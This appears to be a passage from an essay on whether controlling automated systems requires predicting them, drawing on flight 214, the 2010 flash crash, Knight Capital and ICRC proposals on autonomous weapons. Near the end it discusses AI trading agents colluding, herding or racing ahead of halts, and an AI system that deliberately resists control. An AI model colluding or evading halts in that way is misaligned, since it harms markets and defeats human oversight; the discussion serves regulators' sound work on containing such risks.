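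The NTSB's timeline of the last 35 seconds, which Albright, in *Case Study*, reproduces at length, shows how little time was left:

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed reaches the target with the engines still at idle |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Runway lights show the aircraft slightly low |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show it far too low |
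| 11 | 124 | 114 | An alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Speed reaches its lowest point |
| 0 | 0 | 106 | The aircraft hits the seawall |

The instructor recalled seeing a speed of 120 knots at about 200 feet, roughly 18 seconds before impact, and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He moved the thrust levers about 11 seconds later. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the wall if the crew had begun a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) 11 seconds before impact, but they began it seven seconds before. The engines were turning at 24 per cent of their rated speed when the aircraft passed 500 feet and had reached 92 per cent when it hit the wall, but the extra thrust had too little time to act.

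The automation was only one cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew's poor management of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late go-around, and it listed fatigue and inadequate training among the contributing factors. At 500 feet, the aircraft was descending too fast with too little thrust, so the airline's rules required a go-around. The crew continued the approach, as pilots do in about 97 per cent of unstable approaches.

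### Automation surprise and mode confusion

*Mode confusion* means being mistaken about which mode an automated system is in, or about what the system does in that mode. It often leads to an *automation surprise*, in which the crew expects the automation to do one thing and it does another. Researchers had studied both for more than twenty years before flight 214. According to AeroSafety World (2008), the accident most often cited for drawing attention to mode confusion is the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, where the crew and the autopilot had worked against each other.

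In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods studied the problem with a survey, observations of pilots in training and a simulator experiment. They focused on the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a route its pilots have entered. They were following up research on the Boeing 757, in which about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them.

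For the survey, Sarter and Woods wrote to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of those who replied, 45 per cent agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the figure isn't a reliable rate for all pilots, but the descriptions in the replies show what the surprises were like.

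In one report, the aircraft failed to start its descent at the displayed point. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet rather than the planned 31,000, and the pilots hadn't changed the figure in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. In another 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command from the pilots, because it had reached a target or a safety limit had been triggered.

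The simulator experiment tested whether pilots could anticipate the automation while flying. Twenty experienced pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on a trainer built for teaching the flight management system. Sarter and Woods planned the flight around the kinds of problem they had found in the survey and the training observations. Some tasks were routine, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. Others required knowing what the system would do. For example, after a pilot entered a new cruise speed and altitude, the researchers asked whether those values would carry over to the descent. An observer recorded each pilot's actions on a sheet that laid out the possible courses of the flight.

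The pilots in the experiment could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge that could affect them in unusual situations when time was short. Such gaps can stay hidden for years because an ordinary flight may never depend on the missing knowledge. The trainee captain of flight 214 had flown for 9,684 hours by the time of the crash, though few of them in a 777.

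### Predictable to the engineers but not to the crew

The autothrottle on flight 214 followed written rules. Once it was in hold, it would stay there until one of five things happened:

- the aircraft reached the target altitude
- the pilot selected a new autopilot or autothrottle mode
- the pilot turned off the switches that arm the autothrottle
- the pilot pushed the thrust past its upper limit
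- the autopilot was off and both flight director switches were off at once (the flight director displays steering guidance to the pilots)

Anyone who knew this list and the switch positions could have predicted, more than a minute before impact, that the levers would stay at idle until a person moved them. The aircraft was descending far below its target altitude, and nobody was about to choose a new mode. The fifth condition, having both flight directors off, was nearly met and could have saved the flight. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on, but this crew turned off only one. If both had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots.

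Whether the autothrottle was predictable depends on who was predicting. Boeing's engineers could have predicted its behaviour exactly, but the pilots had to act on a prediction. After the accident, investigators described almost the same situation to four Asiana instructors and asked what would happen once the pilot had pulled the levers back. Two correctly said that the autothrottle would go into hold, one said that it would stay in speed mode and push the levers forward again, and one didn't know.

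The misunderstanding went beyond Asiana. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, pointed out that in 2010 a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been alarmed when a Boeing 787 with nearly the same autothrottle logic didn't hold its speed. The test pilot had 500 hours in the 777. One of the trainee's ground instructors had seen the behaviour three times and called it an "anomaly", though Boeing had designed the system to work that way. The logic is also easy to get backwards. According to Informa Markets, the 777's autothrottle will add thrust at low speed if it is completely disconnected, but not if it is connected and in hold.

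The engineers could predict what the autothrottle would do after each action by the pilot, but even they could not predict which actions a tired crew would take. Probably nobody could have predicted the whole sequence.

The case also shows that direct control can still work and yet fail to prevent harm. For about 24 seconds after the speed reached 137 knots, the crew could probably have saved the aircraft by pushing two levers forward and climbing away. They didn't because they didn't foresee the need. By the last 11 seconds, that failure to predict had led to a loss of control. The levers still worked, but the crew could no longer use them to avoid hitting the wall, because the engines needed time to build up thrust and the aircraft needed time to respond to it.

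A surprised crew can still use its controls in time. Some pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey couldn't get out of the automatic approach mode when air traffic control told them to turn. In one case, the pilots switched off all the automation and flew the aircraft themselves. The problem was obvious because the aircraft didn't carry out their command. On flight 214, the autothrottle did nothing, which is much harder to notice.

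The crew could also have managed without predicting the autothrottle, by watching the airspeed. This was roughly Boeing's position. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that Boeing pointed to "numerous cues" that the crew could see and feel, while Asiana complained that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery. Boeing seems right that watching the speed would have been enough. But the NTSB names "expectancy" as one reason the pilots watched it poorly, along with workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The trainee's confidence in a false prediction was in this respect worse than having no prediction, because if he had known that he couldn't predict the autothrottle, he would have had a reason to check the speed more often.

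### Whether better training would solve it

One could blame all this on poor training and a poor display, which airlines and manufacturers already know how to improve, and the NTSB's advice supports this view. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA called for better training on the 777's autothrottle modes and a demonstration of when the autothrottle doesn't protect against low speed. It also called for a review of the aircraft's speed control, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive, and for rules requiring low-energy alerts suited to the phase of flight. Boeing had designed the 777's existing alert for cruising, when a pilot has far more height in which to recover.

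Experience also helps. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 54 per cent of pilots new to highly automated cockpits agreed that there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown such aircraft before. The second group had only 19 pilots, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Fixes have been slow. After the test pilot's complaint, Boeing added clearer guidance to the manuals for the 787, but not to those for the 777. The FAA asked an advisory group to consider low-energy alerts in January 2018, more than three years after the NTSB's recommendation. In a later bulletin, the FAA (2022) warned that a different feature of the automation during takeoff, present in both aircraft, "may not be known to all pilots". *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) cites the NTSB's conclusion from earlier research that pilots often miss mode changes, particularly unexpected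 ones. The display on flight 214 did show "HOLD", but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

But a slow remedy still works, and the objection seems largely correct for the 777. Boeing and Asiana could have given the pilots the knowledge they lacked, because it already existed. A better display might even have removed the need for the pilots to know it.

When a system has learned its behaviour from data, the missing knowledge may not exist. Training produces a large set of numbers that determine what the system does. An engineer can inspect all of these numbers, but she can't read them as she would read the five conditions for leaving hold. She can run the system to see what it does in a given situation, but someone has to think of the situation first. If flight 214 had had an autothrottle of this kind, Boeing might have had no list of conditions to put in the manual.

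Engineers can still surround a learned component with ordinary written rules, such as a minimum speed below which a conventional system takes over, and pilots can learn those rules. Pilots can also learn through practice how the component tends to behave. But practice mostly teaches them about common situations, which the pilots in the simulator experiment already handled well.

### What European regulators ask of learned systems

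The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aircraft. Its first proposal, published in 2025, covers AI that assists a person (level 1) and AI that works together with a person (level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to the EASA page for the first proposal, the objectives are to support the use of AI in particular areas of aviation and to set up a comprehensive framework for trustworthy AI. The agency expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety.

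In a paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably within a "declared operational domain", meaning the conditions in which its makers claim it works. The makers must set requirements and test the system against them, including for robustness. They must also control how they collect, select and label the data, and check that the data represent the conditions the system will meet. Monitoring continues while the system is in use.

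A company that builds a camera system to recognise runways might declare that the system works in daylight, in good visibility and on paved runways, and support the claim with thousands of test approaches. It would not have to explain how the system recognises each runway. The claim would be a coarse prediction that errors will be rare under those conditions, and it would be reliable only to the extent that the tests resembled real flights.

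Evidence of this kind wouldn't by itself have prevented the crash of flight 214, because the autothrottle did what its designers intended. EASA's proposal also covers human factors, which were the problem on that flight. A pilot using the runway camera would need to know its declared conditions and notice fading light early enough to land without the camera.

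## The 2010 flash crash: a market halted without being predicted

The crew of flight 214 could have kept up their speed by watching it, without predicting what the autothrottle would do. On 6 May 2010, a futures exchange in Chicago similarly dealt with a falling market without forecasting the fall. In what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Trading programs from many separate firms drove much of the fall. Then an automatic rule at the exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover.

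### From a sell order to a five-second pause

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and their staffs published the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints the summary.

Investors were already nervous that afternoon about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

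At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used a mix of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

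The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too.

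Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders passed over 27,000 contracts back and forth among themselves but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of trading volume, so this trading alone called for it to sell about 2,400 more contracts. The program in effect treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, even though standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as in the four minutes before.

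At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's "stop logic" paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and soon afterwards it began to rise. The pause had broken the loop between the programs, even though the order that started it was still active. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising fast.

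The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with restoring balance. CME had an interest in saying so, and a single afternoon can't show whether the price would have recovered anyway. But the regulators' staff also thought the pause had helped, and the timing is consistent with that. According to the futures industry body FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the market at first stayed much thinner than before.

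CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The fund, the high-frequency traders and the other firms each had a program that did roughly what its owner had set it up to do. Each owner could presumably have switched its program off, but nobody seems to have foreseen what the programs would do together. Some firms told investigators that they had feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

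### When each firm used its own off switch

Many firms switched off their trading systems, which made the second half of the crash worse. These systems paused trading automatically after sharp price moves, to give people time to check what was happening. At about 2:45, many of these pauses began together. The people in charge had to decide whether the prices were real or came from faulty data. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades but not others, leaving them with shares they hadn't meant to own. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely.

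Each firm's decision was sensible for that firm. But these firms normally supplied most of the offers to buy, so the remaining sellers found almost nobody to sell to. While the E-Mini was recovering, some individual stocks kept falling. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. These prices came from placeholder quotes, which firms post to meet an obligation to quote a price at all times and never expect anyone to accept.

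By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. In the preceding 20 minutes, investors had made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades, but a sale at half the 2:40 price still stood, so the harm was only partly reversible.

The firms controlled their own programs, but this didn't give them control over the market. When they paused their programs separately, they removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and kept them in the same place, ready to trade when it ended.

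The SEC worked with the exchanges on a common rule for single stocks, which went on trial in June 2010. If a stock's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, all American markets would pause trading in it for five minutes. This kind of rule is called a *circuit breaker*. Market-wide circuit breakers already existed, but none had tripped on 6 May. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton had asked for brief halts like these, which he called "deep breath mechanisms".

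### Feedback, and what delay does to it

A circuit breaker is a form of *feedback control*: measuring a result and acting when it differs from what one wants. The standard example is a thermostat, which switches the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. It doesn't forecast the weather, and it works equally well whether the room is cold because of frost or an open window.

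The person who installs a thermostat does need to know some things beforehand, such as that the heater warms the room and is strong enough for a cold night. The Chicago exchange also had some knowledge of this kind. According to FIA, the exchange designed its stop logic to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. So the exchange had predicted roughly what kind of trouble might occur, but not when it would occur or which programs would cause it.

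The fund's program also used feedback, but in the wrong direction, like a thermostat that turns the heater up as the room gets hotter. It sold faster as trading volume rose, and its own sales helped raise the volume.

Even well-designed feedback acts only after something has started to go wrong, so it has to be quick. The small calculation below illustrates how quick, but does not model any real market.

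Suppose that a quantity $x$ should stay at zero. At each step a disturbance $d$ pushes it up or down by at most $D$, and a controller applies a correction $u$ of whatever size it likes:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d_t + u_t, \qquad |d_t| \le D$$

The controller's readings are $k$ steps old. It remembers the corrections it has made since the latest reading, so it can cancel everything except the disturbances it hasn't seen. There are $k+1$ of these, namely the $k$ since the reading and the one about to arrive. The error that remains is

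$$|x_{t+1}| = |d_{t-k} + \dots + d_t| \le (k+1)D$$

If all the unseen disturbances push the same way, the error reaches this bound, and no controller can guarantee a smaller bound without forecasting the disturbances.

Suppose $D$ is 2 and serious harm begins when the error reaches 10. If a forecaster can predict each disturbance to within 0.5, the controller can cancel the predicted part in advance. Then only the forecasting errors build up, so 0.5 replaces $D$ in the formula.

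| Delay in steps | Largest error without forecasts | Largest error with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 20 | 5 |

With no delay, the controller is safe and gains little from forecasting. With a delay of four steps, the error can just reach the harmful level, and with a delay of nine steps, it can be twice that. Forecasts reduce the error in the nine-step case to 5, well below the harmful level. Even forecasts accurate only to within 0.9 would keep it down to 9, so the controller doesn't need near-perfect forecasts.

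The limit of 10 stands for harm that nobody can undo. If people could easily undo the harm, an error of 20 lasting a few steps might be tolerable, just as selling at a penny was tolerable for an investor whose trade the exchange later cancelled. People therefore need prediction more the slower their corrections are or the harder the harm is to reverse.

Two assumptions in the calculation implicitly include some prediction, even where the controller has no forecasts. The first is that the controller accounts for its own earlier corrections. People often fail to do this in an unfamiliar shower, when they turn the tap further because the water is still cold and then scald themselves. A controller that cancelled each old reading in full, ignoring corrections that had not yet taken effect, would do much worse than the table suggests. With a delay of two steps or more, its swings would grow without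 limit.

The other assumption, that no disturbance exceeds $D$, is a coarse prediction. If a disturbance of 12 can arrive, the error can pass 10 even with no delay. On 6 May the price suddenly fell nine times as fast as before, and anyone who had used the earlier minutes to judge how long they could safely take to react would have been badly wrong.

A pause avoids the problem of delay by stopping the drift until observers catch up. The price of the E-Mini couldn't move for five seconds, so traders could read it and respond before it changed again. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a big news event, when investors would have real news to assess.

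### What Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem say

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, often come up in arguments about how much a controller has to know. The first is the *law of requisite variety*, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. It concerns situations where, for any one response by the controller, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In those situations,

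$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

A controller with three responses that faces nine disturbances can't reduce the possible outcomes to fewer than three. It would need nine responses to hold the outcome constant. Chin and colleagues, whose account of control draws on Ashby, count speed as part of a controller's variety. On their view, a controller that is strong enough but can't react in time still has too little variety.

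The law's condition doesn't hold for an off switch, because while trading is stopped, every combination of programs has the same outcome, no trades. This is why the exchange's pause could deal with interacting programs that nobody had worked out, even though an off switch has only two positions. A person with an off switch often doesn't need to know what the system would have done next. This works only if stopping is itself safe, as it is for a market paused for five seconds but not for an airliner approaching a runway.

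The second result is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. It proves much less than the paper's title, which people usually quote, seems to imply. The title is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." That sounds like a proof that nobody can control what they don't understand, which would strongly support the first view of prediction and control.

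In the theorem, the system is in some state $s$, the regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulators minimize the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so $r = h(s)$ for some rule $h$.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, always taking one of them would make the outcomes more uniform, so the regulator isn't among the best. If they lead to the same outcome, the variation is unnecessary, so the regulator isn't the simplest.

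Conant and Ashby call the rule $h$ a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. The rule "heater on below 20 degrees, otherwise off" would count as a model, even though it represents nothing about the weather or the walls. A device that kept the room at exactly 40 degrees would score as well as one that kept it at 20, so "good" does not mean good for the occupants.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a regulator has to contain a representation of the system, understand it or predict it. It assumes that the regulator responds to the current state, so it doesn't address forecasting. The delay calculation gives a better reason for wanting forecasts, but that reason doesn't apply when correction is fast.

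Conant and Ashby drew the broader conclusion that a brain has to learn by forming models of its surroundings. This may well be true, but it needs more support than the theorem provides. A designer may need a great deal of knowledge to find the rule $h$ for a complicated system, which a defender of the popular reading could point out, but trial and error sometimes finds a good rule without anybody knowing why it works.

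### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because one of its programs ran out of control for 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

The program took customers' orders to buy or sell shares, split them into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight had put new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The setting that activated the new code on the other seven servers activated the old function on the eighth.

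The old function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold as much as the customer wanted. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that did the counting without retesting the function. So the server kept sending orders long after it had filled each customer's request. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

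Anyone who had known about the eighth server could have predicted this, as Boeing's engineers could have predicted how the 777's autothrottle would behave. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system even sent Knight's staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

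When the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. In heavy trading, the screen's figures also lagged and became inaccurate. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators like these among the ways a controller's sensing can fail.

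The technology team tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, so the problem got worse.

Staff had direct control of the program and could probably have disconnected it from the market much earlier, but they spent the time trying to understand the fault. The order doesn't say outright that they could have disconnected it earlier, but it criticises Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

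To repair the program, Knight's staff had to predict accurately what each change would do, but they could have disconnected it with almost no prediction. A simple automatic check could have disconnected it without anyone having to decide. The SEC suggests one that compares the orders leaving the program with those entering it. This check would have detected that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones, even if nobody at Knight remembered that the old function existed.

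Knight had already had a warning about guarding only against particular causes. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item about test data to a checklist, but it didn't check whether its other systems had enough protection against wrong orders in general. A limit on the result can work even when nobody has thought of the cause. However, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, so an automatic cut-off that tripped too easily would have interrupted many customers' business for no reason.

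### AI trading agents and trading halts

The programs in these two cases followed written rules. Financial firms are now considering AI agents that could devise and carry out trading strategies themselves, and central banks have begun to ask whether halts would still work. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a 2024 speech with two themes, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). One was the complexity and unpredictability of deep learning models, which learn from data through many layers of calculation. The other was that a model told only to maximise profit might collude with others or destabilise the market.

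In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the Bank described the risks as likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. In April the Bank rejected the parliamentary committee's view that it was waiting to see what happened. It said it was running scenarios and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

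In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research. According to Computer Weekly, she warned that this could change quickly. Her main concern was that agents might react in the same way to the same prompts or triggers and so amplify a market's swings. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank is studying this herding with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. One question they are considering is whether markets need "circuit breakers or kill switches", so that a crash set off by malfunctioning AI could be contained by slowing or halting all trading.

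FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that the question is now whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the models do. That requires feedback and a way to stop the models, but not a forecast of each agent's trades. The flash crash partly supports this approach. But the pause in 2010 worked partly because traders differed. Some were still selling when trading resumed, while others had decided that prices were low enough to buy. If most agents came from a few similar models, they might all draw the same conclusion during a halt, and the selling could start again afterwards. Some agents might also learn to expect a halt and hurry to sell before it began. Simulations of herding could give regulators a rough idea of how likely these problems are before they have to rely on a halt.

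*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes using automatic circuit breakers well beyond finance, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee them. In one of its examples, agents compete for energy, or for money in a market, and exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. The paper compares the breakers to market halts and to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. It recommends them for accidents because the trouble should end once something breaks the connection between the systems, as it did for the E-Mini on 6 May, when nobody was trying to get round the stop logic. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, it instead recommends planned, increasingly severe steps, because such a system would adapt to whatever people did.

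Later in 2026, Hall warned that AI trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). A halt triggered by sudden price changes suits the danger of volatility and perhaps that of a shortage of buyers and sellers. It would probably miss collusion, because agents could keep prices slightly too high for years without causing a sudden fall. To catch collusion, regulators would need to predict it well enough to know what else to measure.

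## Autonomous weapons: a proposed ban on unpredictability itself

The five-second pause in Chicago did little harm, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards, but an air strike can't be undone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users can't predict, even if the users could switch them off. Few official proposals come closer to treating the loss of prediction as a loss of control in itself.

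The ICRC defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a *target profile*, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank, and a match triggers the strike. This doesn't require AI, and a landmine is a crude example. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can intervene.

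### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC has held its position since May 2021. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a paper first published in October 2025 and since reissued, sets out the legal reasoning. It recommends that a treaty should:

- ban weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain
- ban weapons that target people directly
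- limit all other autonomous weapons in their targets, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate

A weapon can break one of these rules without breaking the others. A gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence is easy to predict, but it targets people. A weapon that attacks only radars does not target people directly, but it may be unpredictable if it changes its criteria for identifying radars during flight. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would be subject only to the limits, not to either ban.

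The ICRC bases its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons on existing law. The laws of war prohibit weapons that users can't aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if a weapon's workings prevent the user from predicting its output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ban would cover both weapons that are unpredictable by design and the use of otherwise acceptable weapons in circumstances where the user can't foresee their effects well enough.

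The ICRC says that such opacity leads to "a lack of control over their effects". The user may still control the weapon by launching it and calling it back, but she has lost control of its effects on people and buildings, which are what the law is about.

The ICRC's other two recommendations also deal partly with prediction, but of the weapon's surroundings rather than the weapon itself. The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people partly because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look alike to a sensor. The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are likely to remain lawful targets until the strike. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning, by contrast, may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon.

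### Why a recall button isn't enough

*Distinction*, one of the main rules for attacks, requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so a commander whose sound forecast turned out to be wrong hasn't necessarily broken the law.

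A soldier with a rifle can make these judgements moments before firing. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon knows the target profile, the area and the period of operation, but not which object will trigger a strike, or when and where it will happen. According to the ICRC, she therefore has to assess every strike the weapon might carry out, allowing for any change she could reasonably foresee. If a radar stands beside a road, for example, she has to consider the road both when it is empty at night and when children are leaving school.

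Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by such a weapon begins when a person activates it or when an object triggers it, and whether several strikes count as one attack or many. The ICRC argues that the attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person is certain to make a judgement. It finds some support in the existing rules on mines, which treat laying the mine as the act that matters. If the attack began only at the trigger, the law would require a judgement at a moment when there might be nobody making one.

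A commander who can recall a weapon still has to predict its effects before launching it. Proportionality is a test of the decision to attack, so a reckless launch is unlawful even if the operator later prevents the damage by luck. Watching the weapon and calling it back if civilians appear would deal with some cases, and the ICRC wants supervision and timely deactivation for the weapons it would permit.

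The plan to recall the weapon also depends on a prediction that someone will notice the civilians, recognise the danger and get a signal through before the strike. But an enemy may be jamming the radio, or the weapon may fire a second after it finds a match, while the operator needs several seconds to understand what is on the screen. If the commander can confidently predict that the operator will always be in time, the recall button greatly reduces the harm the commander should expect. Otherwise, the commander shouldn't count on it when deciding whether to launch.

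A harder objection is that commanders can't predict soldiers either. Soldiers panic, disobey and misread orders, yet nobody proposes to prohibit them for it. But a commander who sends out a patrol doesn't have to judge every shot in advance, because each soldier has to judge her own shots and answers for them in law. An autonomous weapon, at least on the ICRC's account, makes no legal judgement when it fires, so the commander's forecast has to replace the judgement that a soldier would have made later.

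This is the best support so far for the view that prediction is part of control. The exchange in Chicago managed without foreseeing what the trading programs would do. Someone who regards prediction as only a means could explain much of the difference by pointing out that strikes are quick and irreversible, but that doesn't explain why the reckless commander has done wrong even when the recall works.

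### Predictable, understandable and reliable

The ICRC's formula lists understanding, predicting and explaining together. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate properties. A weapon could be predictable but hard to understand, or the reverse.

Holland Michel also distinguishes two senses of predictability. In the technical sense, a system is predictable if it performs as consistently in use as it did in testing, which is close to what engineers call reliability. In the operational sense, it is predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission and with what effects. Operational predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. Autonomous systems are useful because they can respond to situations nobody described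 to them beforehand, so even one that never malfunctions has some operational unpredictability.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the gap between the two. Suppose that a weapon searches a road for enemy trucks and mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for a target. If $\lambda$ civilian trucks pass each hour and the weapon searches for $T$ hours, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about

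$$1 - e^{-0.01\,\lambda T}$$

| Civilian trucks per hour | Half-hour search | Eight-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (road closed) | 0% | 0% |
| 30 (ordinary day) | 14% | 91% |
| 300 (people fleeing) | 78% | almost 100% |

The weapon's error rate is one in a hundred throughout the table, but its effects range from harmless to almost certain to kill civilians. A test report that gave only the error rate would not tell the commander enough. She also needs to know the number of trucks, which may change after she has launched the weapon. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon intended for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over might strike the same kind of truck carrying civilians away from the fighting.

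The table also shows that limits on use can substitute for understanding the weapon. Closing the road or cutting the search to half an hour reduces the danger even if nobody knows why the weapon makes mistakes. The ICRC says that commanders can assess an autonomous weapon in advance only under strict constraints like these, which reduce the number of possible outcomes.

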